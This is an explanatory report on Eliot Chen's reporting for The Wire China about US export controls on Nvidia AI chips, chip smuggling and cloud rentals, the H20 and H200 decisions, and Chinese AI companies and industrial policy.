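# Eliot Chen's reporting on Chinese technology companies and AI for The Wire China

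## Who Eliot Chen is and what a reader needs to know about AI chips

Eliot Chen is a journalist who covered Chinese business and politics for The Wire China, a weekly digital magazine about China's economy, from about 2021 to mid-2026. Much of his work on artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, especially those made by the American company Nvidia. He reported on why Chinese companies depended on these chips, how the US government tried to cut off the supply, and how restricted chips reached China anyway. He also wrote about Chinese AI companies and Beijing's industrial policy.

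Chen writes about AI as a reporter. Searches under his name turn up no essay on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. The danger that the officials in his articles talk about is mostly that China will catch up with the United States in a technology with military uses.

### Career

Chen grew up in Hong Kong and speaks Cantonese and Mandarin. He wrote a thesis at Princeton University on media manipulation and public opinion in China, which won four awards. Before he became a staff writer, he did research at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank, and at the Human Rights Initiative of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

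Eliot Chen probably joined The Wire China between 12 January and 18 August 2021. Talking Biz News, a website that reports on appointments in business journalism, announced his move in an undated post. Its post number falls between those of two notices about other journalists called Chen, Roush's *Bloomberg News hires Chen as a reporter* (2021), of 12 January, and Ahmed's *Wired hires Chen as senior editor* (2021), of 18 August. He worked from Toronto. His staff page, The Wire China's *Eliot Chen*, still listed him as a current writer on 28 April 2026, but by 26 August it listed him as "former", without naming a new employer. The latest article on the page is his investigation of the server maker Super Micro, which The Wire China's newsletter of 26 April, *The Case of Super Micro's Missing Nvidias* (2026), presented as that week's cover story.

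AI was one part of Chen's work at The Wire China, which also lists his articles on the mining company Zijin, the crisis in North American mining, illicit seafood, a leak from a Chinese hacking company, and the political decline of Wang Qishan, then China's vice president. *Eliot Chen*, from the media database Prowly, includes a piece on Canada's tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles. *Reading Room*, an annotated reading list from Personal Learnings, credits him with *WuXi Waylaid*, a biotechnology cover story from August 2024. On the social network Bluesky, Chen promoted an interview with the Republican senator Tom Cotton and shared a colleague's post about an investigation that The Wire China and The New York Times published together in 2024. Chen was one of the reporters on the investigation, which used confidential documents to trace a jailed billionaire's hidden stakes in the deals of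 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba.

### The magazine and his evidence

David Barboza, a former Shanghai correspondent of The New York Times with two Pulitzer Prizes, founded The Wire China and launched it in April 2020. According to its *About Us* page, it publishes 45 issues a year, each with a cover story of about 3,000 words, and keeps most of its articles behind a paywall at $25 a month or $249 a year. Its parent company also owns WireScreen, a database of Chinese companies and their owners. In *A News Startup Focuses on Making a Business out of Reporting*, Barboza traces the idea to his years at the Times, when he kept wondering what to do with the notes and documents he had collected.

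Chen also relies on documents in his reporting on chips. For *The AI Lockout*, his 2023 cover story on Nvidia and China, he took sales figures and the company's warnings to investors from its annual report. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) starts from court papers. Prosecutors had named a Hong Kong logistics company as a buyer of smuggled chips. Chen looked up the registration of its website and found the email address of a second company, in Shenzhen. He also found regulatory filings in which a supplier described the first company as a subsidiary of the second. After he wrote to the Shenzhen company for comment, The Wire China reported, the Hong Kong company's website went offline. None of this proves who controls whom, and the two companies have no ownership link on paper, but a reader can check each step. In The Wire China's podcast episode *How to Smuggle Chips to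 China*, he discussed how he mapped the ring. His Super Micro story opens with less formal evidence, a video from Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) in which the founder of a Beijing start-up incubator shows off a board of Nvidia chips.

Interviews are the other half of the method, and they are harder to check. The magazine asks reporters to do at least 25, ideally, before writing a cover story, and says it shies away from anonymous sources. But its *Walling Off China* (2025), an account of the US chip controls that Chen wrote with his colleague Noah Berman, relies on conversations with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of whom spoke anonymously, either to discuss internal deliberations or because they feared reprisals from the Trump administration. The article often helps readers by giving the number of people behind a claim ("five people", "four former officials").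 Still, many of these people had designed or administered the policy, so they had reasons to present it favorably and its later loosening unfavorably.

Some of the named experts also appear in more than one article. Gregory Allen of CSIS, the think tank where Chen once worked in a different programme, appears in both *The AI Lockout* and *Walling Off China*. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, appears in *The AI Lockout* and in the smuggling story three years later. Both know the subject well, but a view that one of them repeats across several articles is still one person's opinion.

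A reader also needs to distinguish Chen's judgements from those of his sources. In *The AI Lockout*, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra judges that the controls will slow China's AI development without necessarily stopping it. The article closes with Chen's own judgement that China's only real recourse is to build its own AI ecosystem. He seldom makes such strong claims in his own voice.

### What a GPU does

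An ordinary computer relies on a central processing unit, or CPU, which can do complicated calculations but does them mostly one after another. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia first built GPUs to draw pictures on screens. To do this, the computer must work out a colour for each of perhaps millions of pixels, and although each calculation is simple, there are too many to do one after another.

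Chen (2023), in *The AI Lockout*, explains the difference through a stunt that Nvidia staged in 2008 with the hosts of the television programme *Mythbusters*. A single paintball gun, in the role of the CPU, fired pellet after pellet until it had drawn a crude smiling face. Then a cannon with many barrels fired 1,100 pellets at once and produced a version of the Mona Lisa. He also compares numbers of cores, the units in a processor that do the calculating. Intel's i9, a CPU, has at most 16 and can try 16 passwords at a time, while Nvidia's RTX 4090, a GPU for video games, has more than 16,000. (The ratio overstates the gain, since a GPU core is a much simpler device than a CPU core, but for work of this kind the GPU does win by a wide margin.)

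An AI language model is a very large set of numbers, and training it means adjusting those numbers using large amounts of data. Both training and running the model consist mostly of multiplications and additions. A GPU can do huge batches of these at the same time because they do not depend on one another's results.

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split the work across many GPUs, which have to exchange results before the next step can begin. A GPU sits idle while it waits for data, so the speed of this exchange, called interconnect bandwidth, matters as well as the speed of the chip itself. American officials used both measures in their first controls on AI chips.

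Server makers mount up to eight GPUs on a circuit board called a baseboard and then link many such boards. In the smuggling story, Chen writes that a leading company needs hundreds of thousands of chips for training, but he gives no source. Heim, whom he quotes in the same article, speaks of clusters of a hundred thousand or even a million GPUs for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

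The age of chips matters as well as their number. Curtis Hillegas, who oversees the purchase of Princeton's supercomputers, told Chen that the purchase price is only a third of a system's cost over three years, and electricity and cooling make up the rest. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so Hillegas finds it cheaper to replace chips about every three years. A laboratory that cannot buy newer chips can still train a model on older ones, but training takes longer and costs more in electricity.

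Four names of Nvidia data-centre chips recur in Chen's articles. The A100 was the company's main AI chip when the controls began. The H100 came next and was about three times as powerful, by the estimate Chen cites. The H200 followed, and then the Blackwell line, the most powerful that Nvidia had released when Chen wrote about it in early 2026. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the H100 and H200 as having both civilian and military applications. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 with reduced performance so that it could sell them to China under the rules of the time.

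### Who designs the chips and who makes them

Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories. Since 1998 it has relied on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC buys its machines from a few specialists, most importantly ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. Companies such as Super Micro and Lenovo then build the finished chips into servers, which they sell to data centres.

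China has companies at several of these stages. Huawei designs an AI chip called the Ascend, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, or SMIC, is the country's leading chipmaker. But Chen reported that in 2023 Huawei and the start-up Biren still depended on TSMC to manufacture their AI chips. Chris McGuire, who led research at a congressional commission on AI before he joined the Biden administration, told The Wire China that American analysts looking at these stages "realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain."

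Software ties customers to Nvidia too. The company had spent more than $10 billion since 2006 on CUDA, the platform programmers use to write code for its GPUs. Anyone who switches to another maker's chip has to rework that code, which Hillegas called "a lot of work".

### Export controls, the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or requires a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on most commercial technology. Few people outside the trade had heard of BIS before 2022. The introduction to *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, The Wire China's interview with the bureau's former head, calls it one of the chief regulators of Nvidia, the world's most valuable company.

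BIS can restrict exports of specific products. For AI chips, it sets technical thresholds, and companies must apply for a licence to sell chips above those thresholds to China. Under the October 2022 rules, officials reviewed applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to.

The US government can also restrict sales to specific buyers. Nobody may sell controlled American technology to organisations on its Entity List without a licence, and the list can include companies that aren't Chinese. The Wire China's *A Really Powerful Tool* (2025) begins with a company from Singapore that had trouble buying American products because of the list. Its lawyer had to plead its case with senior aides to the commerce secretary.

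The first Trump administration put Huawei on the list in 2019 but was disappointed with the result. Allen told Chen and Berman that suppliers kept selling to Huawei, arguing that goods never shipped from the United States were not American exports. A chip that TSMC made in Taiwan and shipped to Shenzhen, for example, never passed through the United States.

In 2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule. If a factory anywhere in the world makes a product using certain American equipment, software or know-how, the rule lets BIS treat that product much as if it came from the United States. TSMC uses such technology, so it needed an American licence to make chips for Huawei, and it risked losing its own supplies if it ignored the requirement. Two years later the Biden administration used the same approach for AI chips for China as a whole, to stop companies in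 other countries from stepping in as sellers.

The rule is broad on paper, but allies resent it, and Washington has not always applied it as fully as it could. When BIS extended it in December 2024 to advanced chipmaking equipment from anywhere in the world, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, home to Tokyo Electron and ASML. American officials had spent years persuading both governments to adopt their own controls.

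There is also a practical weakness, because a seller or official checking an order has to rely on the buyer and destination listed in the paperwork, and a buyer can lie about both. When goods end up with a customer or in a country other than the one declared, the trade calls it diversion.

The dates of Chen's articles matter because the rules on selling chips to China keep changing, and a chip that is legal in one article can be banned by the next. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the export controls of 2022 to 2024, criticizes their "shifting rules and continuous churn of updates". When *The AI Lockout* appeared in March 2023, Nvidia could sell the A800 to Chinese customers, but BIS banned those sales seven months later. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which had previously been barred.

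## How Washington restricted China's access to AI chips, 2023 to 2025

In late August 2022, the Commerce Department ordered Nvidia by letter to stop selling the A100 to Chinese customers. Chen opens *The AI Lockout* with this letter, which put $400 million of the company's sales for the quarter at risk. Nvidia's share price fell 6 percent. But by the time the article appeared in March 2023, Nvidia was selling a modified chip in China and reporting record sales. Chen judged that the restriction was mainly hurting China, which he argued had lost a software ecosystem as well as a chip.

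### CUDA lock-in

Programmers stay with CUDA partly to avoid reworking their code. Nvidia also supplies libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for common tasks. Hans Mosesmann, a semiconductor analyst, told Chen that a drug research laboratory could start from these libraries instead of hiring 100 to 150 engineers to write its own. Each customer also gives others a reason to buy Nvidia chips. For example, Princeton researchers take their largest calculations to the federally funded Texas Advanced Computing Center, so its machines have to run code written for Princeton's Nvidia chips.

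Chinese developers had also adopted Nvidia's technology. In 2011 Nvidia and China's Ministry of Education began to offer CUDA courses at universities, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all became Nvidia customers. Chen cites an estimate by Fubon Securities, a Taiwanese brokerage, that 95 percent of China's large data centres ran on Nvidia chips. He doesn't explain how Fubon reached this figure, but other evidence in the article also suggests that China relied heavily on Nvidia. A study of Chinese language models co-authored by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, found that developers had trained most of them on Nvidia chips. AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor, expected no material loss from the restrictions that could cost Nvidia $400 million.

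The lock-in did not last as well as the article might suggest. By August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described Chinese-made chips as having cornered the home market. This doesn't show that programmers had come to prefer them, since both governments were by then limiting the supply of Nvidia chips.

Several of Chen's sources expected the controls to slow China without stopping it. Chinese companies and local governments had stockpiled A100s before the ban. But Ding found that researchers using less efficient Chinese chips had cut training runs short, possibly because of their budgets, and analysts told Chen that China could easily need a decade to build a factory to rival TSMC's. On the whole, the sources' view has held up. Chinese companies still release competitive models, although King (2026) projects in *How much US compute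 is China renting from the cloud?* that China will own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States in 2026.

### The A100 and the A800

The October 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it reached limits on both computing power and interconnect bandwidth. BIS scored computing power by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. It set the bandwidth limit at 600 gigabytes per second. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

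| | Computing power (score) | Interconnect bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the October 2022 rule | 4,800 | 600 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 |

For the A800, Nvidia kept the computing power of the A100 but cut the interconnect bandwidth by a third. This put the chip below the second limit, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. The cut had little effect on models that fit on a few chips, but a larger effect on models split across thousands. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Chen that people might be overemphasizing interconnect bandwidth, since computing performance had mattered more in the history of the field.

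Officials added the second limit to separate the A100 from Nvidia's gaming cards, which have almost as much computing power, because they wanted to avoid restricting gamers. Chen notes that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had used such gaming cards anyway. He also saw that Nvidia could slow the interconnect on later chips, as it did with the H800.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and made a score of 4,800 enough by itself to trigger the controls, so Nvidia could no longer sell the A800 to China. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China*, officials had argued about the new limit for months. One person said that the Commerce Department had proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the White House and three other agencies had refused.

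### Renting chips through the cloud

A Chinese company can use chips outside China by renting servers in, for example, a Singapore data centre, sending its data and code over the internet, and collecting the trained model when the job is done. Because no chip enters China, the 2022 rules didn't require a licence for this. In *The AI Lockout*, Chen cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek and SenseTime, two AI companies on the Entity List, were renting A100s this way. His October 2024 cover story, *The Cloud Conundrum*, is about the practice. It is also listed as The Wire China's *The world's AI ambitions are currently tethered to the U.S.-built cloud* (2024).

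BIS could not easily close the gap because it would have had to ban rentals outright or decide which customers and uses need a licence, as CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* explains. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggested that Chinese companies might commonly turn to overseas clouds if their own chips fell far enough behind. Osawa and Holmes, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, later found that both companies were offering Chinese customers Nvidia servers outside China. Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* described the same practice at Amazon. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that the department was seeking more resources to deal with the problem.

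According to Personal Learnings, which credits *The Cloud Conundrum* to Chen, he argues that this "loophole" could be an American advantage and that Washington should use it more actively. Heim had given the reasoning in *The AI Lockout*. A seller cannot take back a chip, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. The customer also has to hand its data to a foreign company, and Chinese law requires approval before some of that data leaves the country.

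This argument has some problems. The threat of a cut-off works only while the customer still needs the servers, and a company that has finished training a model can take it home. The provider must also know who its customer really is, and Washington must be able to give the provider orders, which is easier with Amazon or Microsoft than with a foreign company. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was getting Blackwell chips through a cloud company in Malaysia. Nvidia replied that the rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design".

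Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent, but King estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's total by more than 60 percent. The percentage is large mainly because China owns so little compute. If it owns 5 percent as much as the United States, an extra 60 percent would be only 3 percent of the American total.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that restricting chip sales but not rentals is logically inconsistent, and BIS came to agree in November 2026. Under its new rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total score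 of 12 million, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s, which score 4,992 each, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

Licensing suits Chen's idea better than a ban would, because officials can grant a Chinese company access and later revoke it. But BIS (2026) presents the rule only as a way to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that if Washington restricted only foreign data centres, Chinese companies might rent in the United States instead. Washington would have the most leverage over them there.

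### From think-tank papers to the October 2022 rule

*Walling Off China*, Chen and Berman's cover story of September 2025, traces the policy to two institutions outside the executive branch. One was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank then led by Jason Matheny, where Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan helped write reports calling for tighter control of chips and the machines that make them. The other was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where Chris McGuire led research, and which recommended export controls in a 750-page report in 2021. All five men joined the Biden administration that year and helped carry out the policy they had proposed. They began with controls on chipmaking machines and then added controls on the chips themselves.

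President Biden gave officials mixed instructions. Former officials recall him asking for narrow controls and telling them to "use a scalpel", but four people say he told his team to "go for the jugular" on competition with China more broadly. The planning affected Russia before it affected China. Two people told Chen and Berman that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States shouldn't use the foreign direct product rule against Russia if it was going to use the rule against China. The United States did so after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

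Officials moved faster that summer for two reasons. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then, in August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official says the exercises made it easier to go ahead, though the controls were not a response to them. On 16 September Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", and BIS published the rule on 7 October. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, called the rule "a strangling".

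The rule would have achieved much less if Chinese chipmakers could have bought the same machines from ASML or Tokyo Electron. The Dutch and Japanese governments were reluctant to impose similar controls, so Washington acted first and kept negotiating with them. In January 2023 Sullivan met his two counterparts separately at Blair House, the government's guest residence, and gave them a piece of fabric with three arrows stitched together, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. Both governments agreed by the end of the month.

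Washington's allies had their own reasons to restrict exports, but the United States was also clearly pressing them. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told Chen and Berman that Japan wanted to keep AI from the Chinese military, and that it could accept lost profits but not a conflict with the United States. A person familiar with later talks said that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, was willing to threaten allies. The three governments still disagreed about which tools to restrict and whether their engineers could service machines in China, and the American rules remained the strictest.

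Nvidia's sales in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024 despite the controls, although China's share of the company's revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster. BIS kept adding rules. It tightened its scrutiny of chip factories after news that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, and in December 2024 it restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. That month, Raimondo called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

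The largest addition, the AI diffusion rule, came in January 2025, in the administration's last days. American officials worried that China was buying chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and the rule would have sorted the whole world into tiers with different licensing requirements. Michael Horowitz, who worked on it at the Defense Department, told Chen and Berman that having more American chips abroad makes it more likely that some reach China, but that strict limits could leave markets for Chinese companies to fill. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule, as did David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who wanted to stop diversion but keep legitimate sales to the rest of the world. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025.

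### The H20 deal

By then the Trump administration was dismantling the offices that had designed the controls. It fired David Feith, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, and later closed his directorate. The State Department closed its office for critical and emerging technology. Chen and Berman report that BIS lost at least 30 percent of its export policy and licensing staff to cuts and resignations, and that tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck. A former official compared the situation to running a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists". The administration did ask Congress to raise the bureau's funding by 59 percent.

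Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took his case to President Trump. The Biden administration had allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. According to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In August Trump agreed to the sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, and set the same terms for an AMD chip. When Chen and Berman published their article, officials still had not written the deal into any rule, and Nvidia could ship some H20s without paying.

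Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told Chen and Berman that the deal gave China a bridge until it could make enough advanced chips itself. Sullivan said that chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". But Nvidia argued that its chips were no more of a threat than jetliners or pickup trucks, and that the Biden controls had enriched Huawei. According to Rhodium Group, a research firm, the administration's version of this argument is that if Washington never moves its performance limit, Huawei will take the Chinese market as soon as it can match that limit. Some Republicans in Congress agreed, and Semafor cites Senator Todd Young's worry that blocking the H20 could cede ground to Chinese companies.

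Much of this depends on how many good chips China can make. If Huawei can soon supply the market, a ban mostly helps Huawei, but if it can't, American sales relieve a shortage that is holding China back. Administration officials disagreed about this. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told lawmakers in June 2025 that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. That estimate supports Tobin's case more than the administration's. But in August, Sacks criticized the Biden rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export.

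Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, called the military justification for the controls "a nice lie". He said that the Chinese army would use AI with or without the H20, and that the controls were really about economic competition. He may be right about the army's needs, but if the aim is economic, the controls are supposed to cause a shortage of chips across Chinese industry.

### From the H200 decision to December 2026

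Chen and Berman wrote that a stronger test would be whether Trump allowed an even more advanced chip. Huang wanted to sell a weakened version of the B300, from the Blackwell line, and Trump spoke of cutting its performance by 30 to 50 percent. Heim calculated that even at half its performance, the B300 would outperform the H100. Khan said unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", since buyers could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

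The test came within three months, with a different chip. In December 2025 Trump said that he would allow the H200, which is older than the Blackwell chips but which Nvidia had not weakened at all. On BIS's scale it scores more than three times the limit of 4,800. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the government was to receive 25 percent of the proceeds, and that in January BIS began to review applications case by case. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so the arrangement takes them through the United States, where the government collects the money as a tariff on imports. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.)

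Exporters must also certify that the chips will not serve military or intelligence purposes. The Council on Foreign Relations objects that the volume cap is still very high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) doubts that anyone can verify the certificates, because a buyer can move the chips after import or use a shell company to hide its identity. Chen and Berman had found licensing almost at a standstill, but The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

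Beijing then held the chips back. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers. James reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

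AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the situation in November. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter and said it had stopped shipping, but gave no reason. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips that quarter, each would have cost $4,000, less than half the price Chen gave for an A100 in 2023. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales to China, or the estimate is too high.

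Tobin and the administration both assumed that China would take the chips if Washington allowed it. Chinese companies wanted them, but their government was willing to leave some of that demand unmet to reduce China's dependence on American technology. The H20 and H200 decisions therefore look less important than either side claimed in 2025, at least while Beijing keeps its limits.

In *Walling Off China*, Chen and Berman wrote that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it had rescinded the diffusion rule, but Morrison Foerster explain that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said only that it would not enforce it. The rule was not formally repealed until the remote-access rule of November 2026, and in the meantime it was unclear which of its provisions still applied. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*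 reports that officials feared Chinese companies had legally bought Blackwell servers through subsidiaries abroad, and NewsX cites industry observers who trace the problem to the May 2025 decision. BIS issued guidance to close this loophole. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

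BIS states in its own press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This supports Chen and Berman's account of a sidelined bureau.

In early December 2026, Nvidia is still barred from selling Blackwell chips to China. It can sell the H200 there only under licence and has stopped doing so. The remote-access rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027, and The Wire China reports that experts still see important gaps in the new restrictions. Congress is also investigating. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December about smuggling and Nvidia's compliance with the controls, and has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

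## Chinese AI companies, talent and Beijing's policy, 2024 to 2026

Beijing's refusal to let companies import as many H200s as they wanted showed how much China's AI industry depends on its own government as well as on Washington. Since at least 2024, Chen had been reporting on the markets and industries the Chinese government tried to create and on its efforts to keep people and technology in the country.

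### iFlytek and the tutoring crackdown

In July 2021 the Chinese government cracked down on private tutoring, which had made companies such as New Oriental very profitable. *Teacher's Pet*, which Chen wrote with Matt Dagher-Margosian for The Wire China (2024), is about iFlytek, a company that gained from the crackdown. It opens in Beijing on 15 July 2021, with iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, presenting a new tablet. The reporters write that Liu may have known the crackdown was coming, or may have been lucky.

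Americans mostly know iFlytek because the US government sanctioned it over surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but its core business is education. The Wire China summed up the story in its newsletter, writing that Beijing "didn't just ban private tutoring, it replaced it with AI."

That claim was too strong. By November 2024 officials were letting tutoring companies grow again to support employment, without announcing a change of policy, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024). Yet China Innovation Watch's *iFlytek’s AI tutor doubled revenue in six months* (2025) reports that revenue from the company's "learning machines" rose 104 percent in the first half of 2025. So iFlytek no longer needed the crackdown to sell its devices, even if the crackdown had helped at first.

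### Made in China 2025 after ten years

Made in China 2025 is an industrial plan that Premier Li Keqiang approved in 2015. It used research funding, subsidies, tariffs and tax exemptions to turn China into a leading manufacturing power. Chen grades the plan's ten sectors in *Factory of Dreams*, his April 2025 cover story for The Wire China. He counts six as successes, including electric cars, robots, ships and railways. He counts aerospace and information technology, which includes chips, as failures. He thinks it is too early to judge farm machinery and new materials.

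Chen's own evidence suggests that the plan deserves only part of the credit. China made fewer than 100,000 electric vehicles in 2015 and 6.3 million in 2024. The planners had not foreseen this growth, and many of their targets for cars concerned the fuel consumption of petrol engines. Chinese shipyards delivered only 15 percent more tonnage in 2024 than in 2015, and gained market share mostly because a glut had forced yards in other countries to shrink. MFAT's *Made in China 2025* (2026), an assessment by New Zealand's foreign ministry, is more positive, crediting the plan with speeding up China's move into high-value industries.

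The chip industry matters most for AI. China had spent $142 billion on it since 2014 and still struggled to make advanced chips, those at 10 nanometres and below. Chen thought China was unlikely to catch up soon because the United States restricts sales of the machines it would need. He also cited a forecast by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that China's share of global chipmaking will fall from 24 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2032. This is weaker evidence, since a country's share can fall while its output grows, and the figure covers chips of every kind. The same group expects China to hold 37 percent of the market for older chips, those at 28 nanometres and above, by 2032.

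American officials took the plan more seriously than many foreign observers had at first. The 2018 trade report that justified the first Trump administration's tariffs on China mentioned it 116 times, and officials also cited it as a reason for the chip controls. Beijing stopped using the name in 2018 but kept the policy. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Chen that the next five-year plan was written for a China facing restrictions on foreign technology, and that this was partly a result of the American measures.

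Chen writes that self-sufficiency was not a primary goal of the original plan, but also that Li made domestic substitution central from the start. These statements are consistent only if Li wanted Chinese companies to replace some foreign equipment, and his successors later wanted China to do without foreign suppliers. The limits on H200 imports in 2026 fit the later aim.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

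In March 2025 BIS added about 80 organisations to the Entity List, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. The US government accused BAAI and 11 others of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users close to China's "military-industrial complex" (Taipei Times, 2025). BAAI replied that it was a private non-profit and that the decision had no factual basis (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It also said that it publishes its research and has taken part in international talks on AI safety, according to Cheng's (2025) article in the state-owned China Daily, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*.

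A month later The Wire China (2025) reported that the listing would make it harder for countries to cooperate on the risks of AI. Chen's authorship of this article is unconfirmed. The concern is reasonable, because BAAI brings together the people foreign safety researchers would want to meet. At its conference in June 2024, the heads of Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and ModelBest, four of China's best-known AI companies, discussed the path to artificial general intelligence. The Entity List restricts goods and technology but does not forbid conversation, so any damage would come mainly from American institutions choosing to avoid contact because of the legal risk.

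### Meta's deal for Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks such as buying a train ticket online. Its chief executive, Xiao Hong, founded the original company in Beijing in 2022, launched the agent in March 2025 and moved the business to Singapore. In December Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a deal to buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry then began investigating whether Manus had complied with Chinese laws on export controls and overseas investment.

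Chen, Noah Berman and Rachel Cheung analysed the deal in January for The Wire China (2026). Several of their sources considered it a victory for Washington. Chris McGuire, who had helped design both the chip controls and the limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies, told them that such restrictions also get China's best people and companies to "defect to our side". McGuire was judging his own policies, but Cui Fan, an adviser to the Chinese commerce ministry, had also written that the investment rules "undoubtedly" drove Manus to cut its Chinese ties, and that he had not expected this effect.

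The reporters' evidence doesn't fully support this. Corporate records show that Xiao and his co-founders set up a Singapore company in 2023, but the investment rules didn't take effect until January 2025. Xiao had also given a commercial reason, that overseas customers might pay five times as much for software as customers in China. Manus also had little direct need for restricted chips, since its agent ran mainly on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's restrictions may have mattered more. In 2025 it stopped selling to companies with majority-Chinese ownership, and McGuire said a Chinese Manus would have lost its core product.

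Manus kept some ties to China. Using WireScreen, the reporters found that Xiao was still the legal representative and second-largest shareholder of the Beijing company, and that all the founders were still Chinese citizens. According to Caixin's *Meta's Manus Deal Faces Scrutiny in China Over Tech Exports, Antitrust Concerns* (2026), a journalist asked China's foreign ministry in March about a Financial Times report that the authorities had barred two Manus executives from leaving the country. Beijing blocked the deal in late April. In *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, Gordon (2026) sees the decision as a sign of how far the United States and China are drifting apart over AI.

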